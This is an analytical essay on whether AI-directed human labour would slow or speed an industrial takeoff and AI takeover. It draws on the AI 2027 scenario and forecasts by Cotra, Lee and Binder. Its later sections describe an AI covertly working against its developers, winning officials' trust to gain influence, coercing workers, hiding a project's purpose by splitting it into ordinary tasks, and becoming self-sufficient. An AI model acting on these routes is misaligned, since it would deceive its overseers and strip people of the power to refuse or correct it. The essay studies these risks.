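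The dry counties are the closest parallel to a teleoperated-human phase. They kept their workers and modernised more slowly, as the case for a delay predicts. But the flood also destroyed buildings and equipment, and owners who had to rebuild anyway may have found it easier to change methods. The loss of workers may therefore not explain the whole difference.

Both studies are about farms that lost labour, whereas directed labour would add to the supply. Adding labour may not have the opposite effect of losing it, since a grower who already owns a harvester won't sell it just because workers are available again. The cheap labour in these cases also did nothing to improve the machines, while directed workers would be training the robots that replace them.

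The bracero study still helps distinguish how labour supply affects buying machines from how it affects inventing them. Tomato growers could switch within a few years because engineers had already built the harvester, but strawberry growers faced the same labour shortage and no machine appeared in time. By the same reasoning, plentiful directed labour would mainly delay sales of robots that already work. It would have less effect on when someone invents a good robot hand, particularly if developers expect a very large market and AI does much of the engineering.

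### One person beside the machine

Lee thinks people and machines will go on working together for a long time. He argues that for most tasks, a simple machine that is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid can already do 90% of the work. A person only has to put the box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, pay someone to do the rest, and use both the machines and the workers to expand production.

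Frequent repairs, which Lee sees as a main weakness of today's humanoids, would cancel the savings. A week of continuous work at $30 an hour saves about $5,000, so a $30,000 robot that needed a $6,000 repair every week would lose money however good its software was. In rich countries, the cost of repairs is a stronger reason for delay than cheap labour. Even after someone builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

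Binder is much less worried about hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such crude equipment, a capable AI should be able to too. Designers could also attach a drill directly to a robot's arm so the robot wouldn't have to grip one.

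This argument is persuasive about dexterity but doesn't address durability, since an amputee's hook has no motors to wear out. Lee partly concedes the point about hands, agreeing that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Industrial arms bolted to a factory floor last for years. The disagreement depends mainly on whether a robot that walks, climbs and crawls under houses can last as long, and conference demonstrations provide little evidence of this.

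### How quickly robots could build more robots

Lee's partnership of people and machines may not hold back growth for long. Binder calculated how fast an economy could expand if robots and AI did all the work, using the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables are from 2017, and similar ones show how much equipment each industry has. Binder treats robots and chips as further goods for the economy to produce, then looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if all of its output went into expansion. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this. In a simplified form:

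x = Ax + Wx + gKx

Here x is the output of each industry, A the materials used to produce it, W the equipment that wears out, K all the equipment that production requires, and g the growth rate. Suppose there is only one industry, which produces $100 of goods a year. It uses up $50 of materials and wears out $10 of equipment, which leaves $40 for expansion. If it takes $60 of equipment to produce $100 a year, growth is 40/60, or 67% a year, and output doubles in about a year if new equipment starts producing immediately. Those numbers are invented, but Binder's 402 industries also give a doubling time of roughly a year.

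Surprisingly, making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result, because they make up such a small share of the total. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would be 20 months. With today's technology, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Using other methods, Davidson and Hadshar also tentatively estimate that the stock of robots would double in about a year, compared with six years for its most recent doubling, when people built the robots.

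The first doubling would be much slower, because today's economy makes too few machine tools, power stations and robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. In the model, a planner directs investment sensibly across the whole economy, so real companies would probably take longer.

Leaving some tasks to people would not stop this growth at first, because workers replaced by machines could move to those tasks. By Binder's reasoning, Lee's range of 95% to 99% automation allows twentyfold to hundredfold growth, because it leaves people between one task in twenty and one in a hundred. In Binder's model, the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, and each later one takes a year, so twentyfold growth would take a little over eight years. Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated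 the remaining tasks by then.

The argument assumes that people can do the leftover work wherever it turns up. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person, an unemployed accountant in Ohio can't fill the gap, even with instructions through an earpiece. AI direction makes skill less of an obstacle, because coaching could prepare the accountant for whichever jobs remained nearby. So directed labour makes Binder's argument more plausible. It would let an economy with imperfect robots grow rapidly, and the teleoperated-human phase could gradually turn into industrial takeoff while people still did a small but necessary share of the work. This leaves open how many people AI systems would need at that point.

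### What a long wait could do

If something held robots back for ten years, growth might be more abrupt when they came. AI would have kept improving during the delay, and robot software could have learned from billions of hours of directed work. The first doubling is slow when power stations and machine tools are lacking, but people might have built these by then. In Binder's model, robots that spread from the beginning would give people about six years of warning, as the time needed to double electricity generation fell from four years to two and then towards one. After a long phase of directed labour, by contrast, output might level off once people were working as well as they could, then start doubling almost every year as soon as robots arrived.

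This is an inference from Binder's figures, and Binder does not make it. It depends on several assumptions:

- AI keeps getting better during the phase, even though few robots are in use.
- Engineers can improve robots without making many of them.
- Directed workers spend the phase building things that robot factories will need, and not mainly houses or consumer goods.
- Whatever was holding robots back disappears quickly and in many places at once.

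The second assumption is doubtful. Industries usually cut their costs by producing more. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve, and the figure for the whole economy was about three. If robots follow this pattern, ten years of building few of them would leave them expensive and unreliable, with much of the learning still to be done. Simulation might replace some of that learning, but it is a poor way to find faults such as an elbow motor that fails after a week in a dusty warehouse.

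The last assumption is unlikely to hold if low wages caused the delay. Robots would reach high-wage countries first and spread gradually as their price fell. A delay caused by a legal ban could end more suddenly. But Binder argues that a ban in one country would move the robot factories to another, because the profits would be so large, and a ban that can be avoided this way would leave little unused.

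An abrupt jump seems most likely if Lee is right that one piece of hardware is missing. Companies could then have excellent AI, plenty of electricity and factories full of AI-directed workers, but no robotic hand or joint durable enough to replace those workers. When a working part was finally developed, nearly everything else would already be in place.

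## Could the people being directed slow or stop it?

Until robots can replace them, the people who do physical work have some power over what AI can build. They can turn down a job, go on strike or tell a journalist what they have seen, and a parliament can forbid companies to use labour this way. A plan that most people would hate can go ahead only if all the workers it needs cooperate. This is the best reason to think that a period of AI-directed human labour would lower the risk of a rapid takeoff, since fully automated factories would have no workers who could refuse.

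For the veto to work, four things have to be true:

- Workers understand what they are building, or at least suspect it.
- Enough of them object.
- Those who object can act together.
- The AI system, or the company that runs it, cannot easily replace them.

Even a successful refusal would mainly slow industrial takeoff. AI that improves its own software does so on chips that are already running, and those chips would keep running if builders walked off a site. The people who maintain data centres and power stations would have to walk out to stop them, and most power stations also supply homes and hospitals. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) similarly argue in *Automation and its Discontents* that a ban on using AI would leave companies free to continue their research, so they could deploy much stronger systems all at once when the ban eventually failed.

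### How many people does AI need?

In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, including those who make the chips, mine the quartz and keep the power on. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people the AI still needs, and track that number as it shrinks.

She also asks Lee about a much later stage, in which millions of robots do nearly all the physical work and a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do the rest. Lee thinks a thousand is far too few, because the tasks left for people, such as climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable or crawling under a house to connect it, would be scattered across mines, forests and neighbourhoods. He first suggests tens of millions of people would be needed, then says he doesn't know whether it would be millions, tens of millions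 or hundreds of millions.

Lee also gives a reason to doubt that AI would ever depend on just a thousand people. If it needed so few, it could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. If he is right, the number of people it needs might stay in the millions for a long time and then drop quickly to zero.

Cotra thinks it matters a great deal how many people are needed. Once that number is down to thousands or hundreds, an AI takeover might need only "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors". The table shows why. It assumes that the world has 3.6 billion workers, that any of them could do the job, and that each person involved has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of reporting the project in any year.

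| People AI needs | Share of the world's workers who must agree | Cost of paying each $1 million a year | Chance that someone reports it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 120 | $30 trillion | Almost certain |
| 1 million | 1 in 3,600 | $1 trillion | Almost certain |
| 10,000 | 1 in 360,000 | $10 billion | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3.6 million | $1 billion | 63% |
| 100 | 1 in 36 million | $100 million | 10% |

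Buying the loyalty of 30 million people at $1 million each would cost $30 trillion, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, so nobody could do it. Many companies could afford to pay a thousand people that much. The threat of exposure lasts longer than the threat of a strike, because one person is enough to expose a project. But an AI system that needed only a thousand people could choose the most loyal. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of talking in a given year, the risk of a leak that year would fall to about 10%.

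The second column weakens the refusal argument even at 30 million. If anyone could do the work, 119 of every 120 workers could refuse and the AI would still have enough. So large numbers alone don't give workers a veto. Workers also have to be hard to replace, because they live in the right place or know something others don't.

The tasks Lee describes are scattered, which gives workers more power to refuse them. A remote mine that needs 500 people from a town of 2,500 workers has to persuade one in five of them or bring in outsiders. AI coaching reduces that power, because it lets a company replace a skilled striker with a beginner. A walkout by the engineers at ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, would hurt AI companies more than a far larger strike by warehouse packers, but it would hurt them less once an AI system had learned what those engineers know. Neither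 Cotra nor Lee draws these conclusions. If these conclusions are right, a count of the people AI needs should also record how long it would take to replace each group.

### The uranium plant at Oak Ridge

People can do essential work for years without knowing what it is for. During the Second World War, about 10,000 young women, many just out of high school, operated machines called calutrons at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. The calutrons separated the uranium 235 needed for the atomic bomb from heavier uranium atoms. The operators adjusted knobs to keep the output high. Their managers told them that the work would help win the war, and some heard that they were making a catalyst.

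At Berkeley, where the technology came from, only people with doctorates ran the equivalent machines. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who oversaw the plants, feared that Y-12 would need hundreds or even thousands of people with doctorates. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) quotes his recollection of telling the physicist Ernest Lawrence that the young operators were producing more than Lawrence's scientists. Lawrence replied that the scientists weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the operators won the contest that followed.

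This story rests largely on Nichols's memory, and he gives no production figures for either side. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, provides some independent support. He recalls in Y-12's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* that scientists who tried to improve a machine's settings sometimes made its output worse, until the operator took over again.

Nichols attributed the result to the women's discipline, saying the scientists couldn't resist investigating every small movement of a dial. The Department of Energy (2018) gives a similar explanation, adding that the operators simply alerted a supervisor when something went wrong. Rockwell attributed the result to the women's touch, and compared them to a country boy who can tune an old car perfectly without knowing any engineering.

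Lawrence's team also had a harder job than the contest suggests, because they ran each new unit first and worked out how to operate it before handing it over for the company to train its operators. The story is evidence only that once experts have worked out a procedure, people with little training and no idea of its purpose can run it at least as well as the experts. An AI system that planned a project and coached beginners through each step would divide the labour in the same way.

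Keeping the secret took some effort. One operator, quoted by the Tennessee Encyclopedia, remembered that operators could not talk to anyone about what they were doing. Several recalled colleagues who vanished from their jobs, often after asking too many questions. An AI system that listened through every headset could notice a curious worker sooner than a supervisor. It could also divide a project into tasks so ordinary that nobody would become curious.

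Workers today would have some advantages over the women at Oak Ridge, a closed wartime town. They could compare notes online, or show a different AI system a photograph of a strange component and ask what it was for. But the worst leaks from the Manhattan Project came from people who understood it, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A project that AI had planned from start to finish might not include anyone who understood it.

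Even if the operators had understood their work, they might not have refused to do it. Ruth Huddleston, one of the operators, learned what she had been making when news of Hiroshima reached the plant. Her first thought was that her boyfriend would be coming home. When she heard how many people had died, she disliked having had a part in it, but she also felt that somebody had to do it. This is only one woman's memory, and most Americans supported the war. A government that presented an AI project as equally urgent might win the same reluctant acceptance.

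A boss can also overrule an objection on the spot because the work is urgent. Rockwell tells of a man trapped against a machine by a large steel plate that a magnet held in place. His colleagues begged their boss to switch the magnet off. The boss refused because restarting it would take days and, he had heard, the war was killing 300 people an hour. They had to prise the man free with timber, and he was not badly hurt.

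### Striking against an algorithm

Software that assigns work can punish people who refuse it. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised its riders. Its system gave riders less access to shifts if they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, use the case to show how an algorithm can quietly punish collective action. A company could do this unintentionally, since any program that ranks people by reliability will tend to rank strikers low.

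Fear of a low rating affects which jobs people accept. In research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. In its survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. People who accept rides they think unsafe are unlikely to refuse a well-paid wiring job just because its purpose is unclear.

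The punishment can also be hard to see. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers whose invitations from clients dwindle to nothing over months, and asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them. A builder who stopped getting work after asking awkward questions would find it just as hard to prove that the questions were the reason.

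Workers still find ways to fight back. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps at the same time so that the software would detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares. Such tricks work because the app has little information about what drivers are doing. They would be harder to use against an AI system that received continuous video and audio from a worker's headset.

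Formal organising has had some success too. In October 2026, fourteen unions of Greek delivery workers jointly asked their government for stronger protections (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). After Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, Spanish authorities pursued the company for about 450 million euros in contributions and fines. These disputes show that people managed by an app can act together and win. But these workers were fighting over their own pay, employment status and dismissal. Refusing good wages because of what a finished factory might later do would take a different kind of solidarity.

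Sterri and Skjelbred hope that job losses could produce that solidarity. They want labour movements to force an international ban on the most advanced AI research, with help from small businesses and employers' groups that AI also threatens. They think this would work only if automation came suddenly. When jobs disappear gradually, people find new ones or blame themselves for failing to keep up, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred even consider letting automation run ahead so that workers feel enough pain to act, although they concede that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power.

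A period of AI-directed human labour would probably soften the shock of job losses to AI. Office workers who had lost their jobs could move into manual work, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, and an accountant who has found work on a building site has less reason to protest. But the new work might create a different grievance, because people who take orders from the same system all day have a common target, unlike unemployed people scattered across many industries.

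Another weakness in the plan is that a backlash might come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred discuss the objection that AI will become dangerous long before it has spread far enough through the economy to cause one. Directed labour would bring many more people into daily contact with AI, but by then the software might already be superintelligent.

### What European law requires

The most developed law on taking orders from software is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, which has a chapter on algorithmic management. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by 1 December. Lithuania seems to be the fourth,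 based on the countries tagged in a Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft.

Simet and Bacciarelli, together with The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), describe its main requirements:

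- If a platform controls people's work, the law presumes that they are its employees unless the company proves otherwise.
- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and workers can contest significant decisions and ask a human to review them.
- Only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and must give workers a private channel in which to talk and organise.

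The private channel would help workers coordinate, and the rule on dismissals would make automatic retaliation harder. But the rule depends on the human who applies it, and a manager with hundreds of cases a day could approve whatever the AI recommended. Regulators sometimes act against automated dismissal. In August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber 825 million euros for firing drivers through automated systems.

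None of these rights would let a worker find out what a project is for. The Y-12 operators could have had all of them and still believed they were making a catalyst. The directive also covers only digital labour platforms, through which about 43 million people in the EU work. A site like RentAHuman might well count as one, but a building firm that gave AI headsets to its own staff probably would not.

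Protection for whistleblowers might matter more, but governments have been slow there too. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany 34 million euros for its delay in adopting a directive to protect them. Unions now warn that some countries plan to use the Platform Work Directive as an opportunity to weaken their existing labour laws. Outside Europe, the International Labour Organization has adopted its first treaty on platform work, but governments still have to ratify it.

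### Pay, rivals and trusted advice

Good wages would win over many people who dislike the idea of an AI boss. Most young women in East Tennessee had few options besides low-paid work in textile mills, so they applied eagerly when Oak Ridge offered more money, a chance to help the soldiers and some independence. If directed labour raised output several times over, companies could afford similar offers. Hundreds of thousands of people have already registered on RentAHuman, although it has little work to offer. This evidence suggests that many people would put up with taking orders through an earpiece all day if the job paid well and looked harmless, though Lee hopes they would not.

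Competition between firms makes refusal harder to sustain. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes a future in which companies run entirely by AI are so much faster and cheaper that they drive out those that still rely on people for decisions. A builder whose crews insisted on a human foreman could lose contracts in the same way. A national law would remove this pressure within one country by binding every firm there, but it would not bind firms abroad.

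Rivalry between states is therefore the more serious problem. Davidson and Hadshar expect huge incentives to pursue an industrial explosion, partly because rival states will compete for the military technology it makes possible. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and whether such a country could lose the race to advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance. A government that can order people to work can ignore their objections. If workers could refuse only in democracies, their refusal might change which country grew fastest without slowing global growth much.

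This reply is weakest where one country controls something that everyone else needs. A rival state could train a million obedient builders and still be unable to produce ASML's chipmaking machines for years. If workers in the Netherlands or Taiwan refused, they could therefore slow AI everywhere, at least until another country could make the same things.

When workers refuse to work, they also give companies a reason to buy machines, as the loss of Mexican workers did for California's tomato growers in the 1960s. A strike by AI-directed workers would be most effective before anyone had built a good robot, but it might persuade investors to pay for one.

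An AI system could also avoid confronting workers by winning the trust of the people who govern them. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep control while depending on people for key physical tasks. It could manipulate or coerce some of them into building what it needed, perhaps in secret, as a misaligned AI does in the AI 2027 scenario.

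An AI trying to avoid being stopped might do better with open advice than with secrecy. Suppose an AI adviser has spent two years helping ministers to cut electricity prices and shorten hospital queues. It then recommends limits on strikes at power stations and subsidies for robot factories, with good economic arguments for both. Ministers would have sensible reasons to agree, and anyone who walked out would be defying their own elected government. This scenario is speculative, but the AI would need only a good record, not extraordinary powers of persuasion. Workers' ability to stop the AI's plans by refusing to work depends on governments being willing to let them do so.

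### Slow organisations

Directed labour could spread slowly even if nobody refused it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. On a building site, similar delays might come from insurers who don't know who is liable for an AI's mistake, or from safety inspectors who want a qualified person in charge.

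*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign them around it. Directed labour might spread faster, because a company could start by giving workers a phone and an earpiece, without changing their tools or building. The larger gains from reorganising whole firms would take longer, and on Narayanan and Kapoor's view they could take much longer than Davidson and Hadshar's "few years".

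These delays aren't a dependable safeguard, because many people will be trying to remove them, including Kapoor and colleagues. They agree that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give the resistance to self-driving cars as an example. After finding a bottleneck, they would ask whether society can safely widen it.

Cotra expects much less delay in the AI industry itself, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will hold back adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. People in the industry like new technology and are already automating their own research, and an AI company with a slow supplier could do that supplier's work itself. Her view is compatible with that of Kapoor and colleagues if hospitals and house builders change slowly while data centres and chip factories,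 which matter more for the speed of takeoff, change fast.

Even a delay of a couple of years is long compared with the 18 months that the AI Futures Project gives for a full-speed takeoff, so much of the rise to superintelligence might happen without directed labour. But the delay would not necessarily strengthen the workers' position, because the AI that eventually directed them would be better at coaching their replacements, designing robots and persuading officials than the AI available two years earlier.

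## In what order would the dangers arrive?

Even if a teleoperated-human phase did not change the speed of takeoff, it could change which dangers people face first and what they can still do about them. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order matters because early changes affect who holds power, and what tools people have, when later changes arrive. For example, an arms race would be a different problem for a government that AI already controls than for one that it does not.

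### Control first, robots later

The most detailed published sequence is the race ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and come to pursue goals of their own:

- In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. The following month, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.
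- By December 2027, Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 is superintelligent and is becoming a trusted adviser to senior American officials.
- In 2028, the United States and China open special economic zones, where AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell displaced workers how to build factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.
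- In 2029, both countries have huge new arsenals. Their AIs propose a peace deal that hands power to a joint successor, which secretly serves neither country.
- In mid-2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. They lose it before directed workers build the first of the new factories. Agent-5 gains its influence by giving good advice, trading favours and lobbying. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

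Agent-5's control is fragile at first. It could attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. The workers it directs then build the factories and robots that let AI operate without human labour.

The scenario's weakest step is how fast robots appear. Production would have to double about every 12 weeks throughout 2028 to rise from the 2024 rate of about 45,000 industrial robots a month to a million a month by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that sustained doubling is much easier from a few hundred units than from half a million, and that people buy most of today's humanoids for research or marketing. Superintelligent engineers would help, but they would still need machine tools that didn't exist yet.

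If the robots took four years instead of one and nothing else changed, extinction would come in about 2033. People would then spend five and a half years, rather than two and a half, under an AI they could not remove.

The forecast dates for the start of the sequence have moved later and then earlier again. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. Rodriguez reports that by September 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July.

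In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues returned to roughly the original dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all expect an AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November. An error that large is a reason to treat the new dates as uncertain too.

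All of these milestones are for cognitive work. If they are reached on time but useful robots are not yet available, the conditions for a period of AI-directed human labour could exist in little more than a year.

### Cotra's six milestones

Whether AI is self-sufficient, and so could outlast humanity, depends on both its abilities and what people have let it do. An AI clever enough to run a power station would still not be self-sufficient if people did all the repairs. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

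Cotra later proposed three milestones on the way, again in Planned Obsolescence. Each depends on what would happen to an industry's output if all the people, or all the AI systems, disappeared:

- At adequacy, the machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
- At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would.
- At supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this point, since a human partner now adds nothing to a chess program.

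No major industry has reached even adequacy. Farming depends on tractors and other machinery for well over 90% of its harvest, but it would still produce nothing without farmers.

Cotra applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, making six in total. AI production includes the chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects research adequacy in the next couple of years, research parity about two years after that, and research supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require using AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

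Lifland and colleagues expect something close to research parity in 2027. They define their milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Their forecast is a few years earlier than Cotra's.

A period in which AI directs human labour comes before production adequacy, the point at which AI can sustain production without people, however much AI contributes to output. If AI direction raised physical output fivefold, losing the AI would cut output by 80%, while losing the people would stop it entirely. AI could therefore account for most of the economy's output and still be unable to make a single chip alone.

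Even production adequacy might not be enough for AI to survive. If AI could replace only one chip for every hundred that wore out, its population would slowly shrink. Cotra also expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. An AI that misjudged this could kill everyone and then fail to keep its own power supply running.

### Taking control without being able to survive alone

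Cotra distinguishes AI taking control from AI killing everyone, because an AI that needed people to survive might still rule them for years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat extinction and permanent disempowerment as outcomes that need separate arguments. People could lose power gradually, without any disaster, as institutions handed more decisions to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the loss permanent only if people had no realistic way to regain their influence.

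By that definition, an AI that governs but depends on human repair crews has not yet won permanently, because people who discovered what had happened could still refuse to work. Once AI production reached adequacy, a strike could slow the AI but not stop it. If the robots in *AI 2027* are good enough, people in that scenario would have perhaps a year or two in which a strike could work.

Directed labour would probably allow an AI takeover by force to happen earlier, because directed workers could build drone factories or hidden data centres years before robots could. It makes little difference to the date of a political takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, because Agent-5 already has the government's trust, but it does make that takeover harder to reverse.

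The effect might be larger for an AI that was not yet superintelligent. Such an AI might be unable to manipulate a government but able to run large building projects, and a workforce would give it power that it could not get by talking. It would also be easier to catch than a superintelligence. Forethought describes a path on which AI transforms the economy before an intelligence explosion, and society learns by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. On that path, an early takeover attempt could fail and serve as a warning.

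An AI without good robots has a reason to keep people alive, because it needs their labour. It would lack those robots whether or not it directed anybody, and directing workers could help it get them sooner. Suppose robots would take ten years to replace people if AI directed nobody, but six if directed workers built the robot factories and supplied the training data. Directed labour would then shorten the protected period by four years. Extinction would come later only compared with a world where good robots arrive together with the AI, and that delay would be due to slow hardware.

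Directed labour could also end AI's dependence on people without a robot workforce. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research to create tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. In that case, a few thousand laboratory workers might do more to make AI self-sufficient than millions of builders. Lee thinks such a technology is possible but might take decades to develop.

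Even while the protection lasts, it deters only an AI that wants to survive and understands that it could not survive alone, and it doesn't deter people. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a model in July 2027, months before superintelligence or directed labour. Once a tester has given it extra training, the model can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists new weapons of mass destruction among the problems that faster research could bring.

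An AI could also need some people without needing everyone. If AI required tens of millions of workers, as Lee once suggested, that would be less than 1% of humanity. The true number would be higher, since those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, but an AI could still survive a catastrophe that killed most people.

How long people would be in this position depends mostly on robots. In *AI 2027*, about two years pass between the loss of control and late 2029, when people realise that they are obsolete. If AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 and became self-sufficient in early 2036, the end of Cotra's ten years, the gap would be about eight years. On Lee's median forecast, it would be nearly half a century, so an AI could govern people for most of their lives while still depending on them.

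### War and the arms race

In *AI 2027*, the arms race and the teleoperated-human phase begin together, because the two governments create the special zones to speed up their military build-up. Agent-5 tells American generals that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. AI-directed workers build factories on both sides, and most of the new capacity goes into further factories, which could later produce either weapons or consumer goods.

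War could also come before the directed-labour phase. In the scenario, the White House asks the Pentagon in August 2027 to plan attacks on Chinese data centres, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that governments may eventually see another country's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much as they would see a rival neighbour's nuclear programme. He added that superintelligence has no equivalent of the norms against using nuclear weapons. Directed labour could do little about this danger, because a lead in software would cause it.

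A lead in directed labour would be less permanent than a lead in robots. Binder points out that when an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the follower's economy also doubles every year, the leader stays four times as large. The gains from directed labour, however, run out. Suppose two equal countries each take five years to raise output fivefold, and one starts two years before the other. The leader would produce at most 1.9 times as much as its rival, and the gap would close seven years after the leader started.

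That might make a desperate attack less tempting, since the trailing country could expect to catch up. But a temporary lead could still be enough to win. In their podcast on industrial growth, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss why twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, and military dominance with it. The leader could also use its extra output to build robots first, which would turn a lead of a few years into a lasting one.

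The phase of AI-directed human labour would favour different countries than robots would. While production depends on manual labour, a country with hundreds of millions of manual workers has a large advantage. Binder expects the reverse under full automation, when a small state with automated industry could have far more firepower than a populous state without it. Authoritarian governments would also benefit most from their power to order people into factories during this phase. Later, they would gain more from their power to direct investment into robots and ignore local objections to new power stations.

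### The people who control the AI

AI could follow its instructions perfectly and still help a few people seize power. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that AI companies could use superintelligence to undermine democratic processes, and that governments could take it over for authoritarian purposes. Kokotajlo imagines one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three AIs. About ten minds would then make almost every important decision, and whoever chose their values would have enormous power.

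Directed labour could extend that power to physical production before robots exist. If AI guidance had raised output fivefold, a company that withdrew it would cut output by 80%. Workers could stop production entirely, but millions of them would have to act together, whereas the company's chief executive could make the decision alone. Output might even fall below its old level, because after several years of following instructions, many workers would have forgotten how to plan the work themselves. Competing AI suppliers would weaken this threat, and a government could demand access to a backup system.

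Human leaders would find it harder to take power by force during the phase, because soldiers and police officers would still be human and could refuse orders. An automated army would remove that obstacle. Would-be dictators might therefore act much as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, using AI to gain political influence first and turning to force only after directed workers had built the robots.

### Jobs, taxes and votes

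Office job losses would be one of the first harms, and they could start before the period of AI-directed labour. In *AI 2027*, junior programmers are struggling by late 2026. By 2028, displaced workers are moving in large numbers to the special zones, which offer very high salaries and company shares. By late 2029, robots have made them unnecessary there too, and most people either pretend to do their jobs or live on a generous basic income.

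They can therefore fall back on manual work for a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that wages might become more equal during this period, because workers who follow an AI's instructions are more interchangeable. A former lawyer might then earn about the same as an experienced bricklayer. The lowest-paid workers would gain, but the bricklayer would lose the extra pay that skill used to bring.

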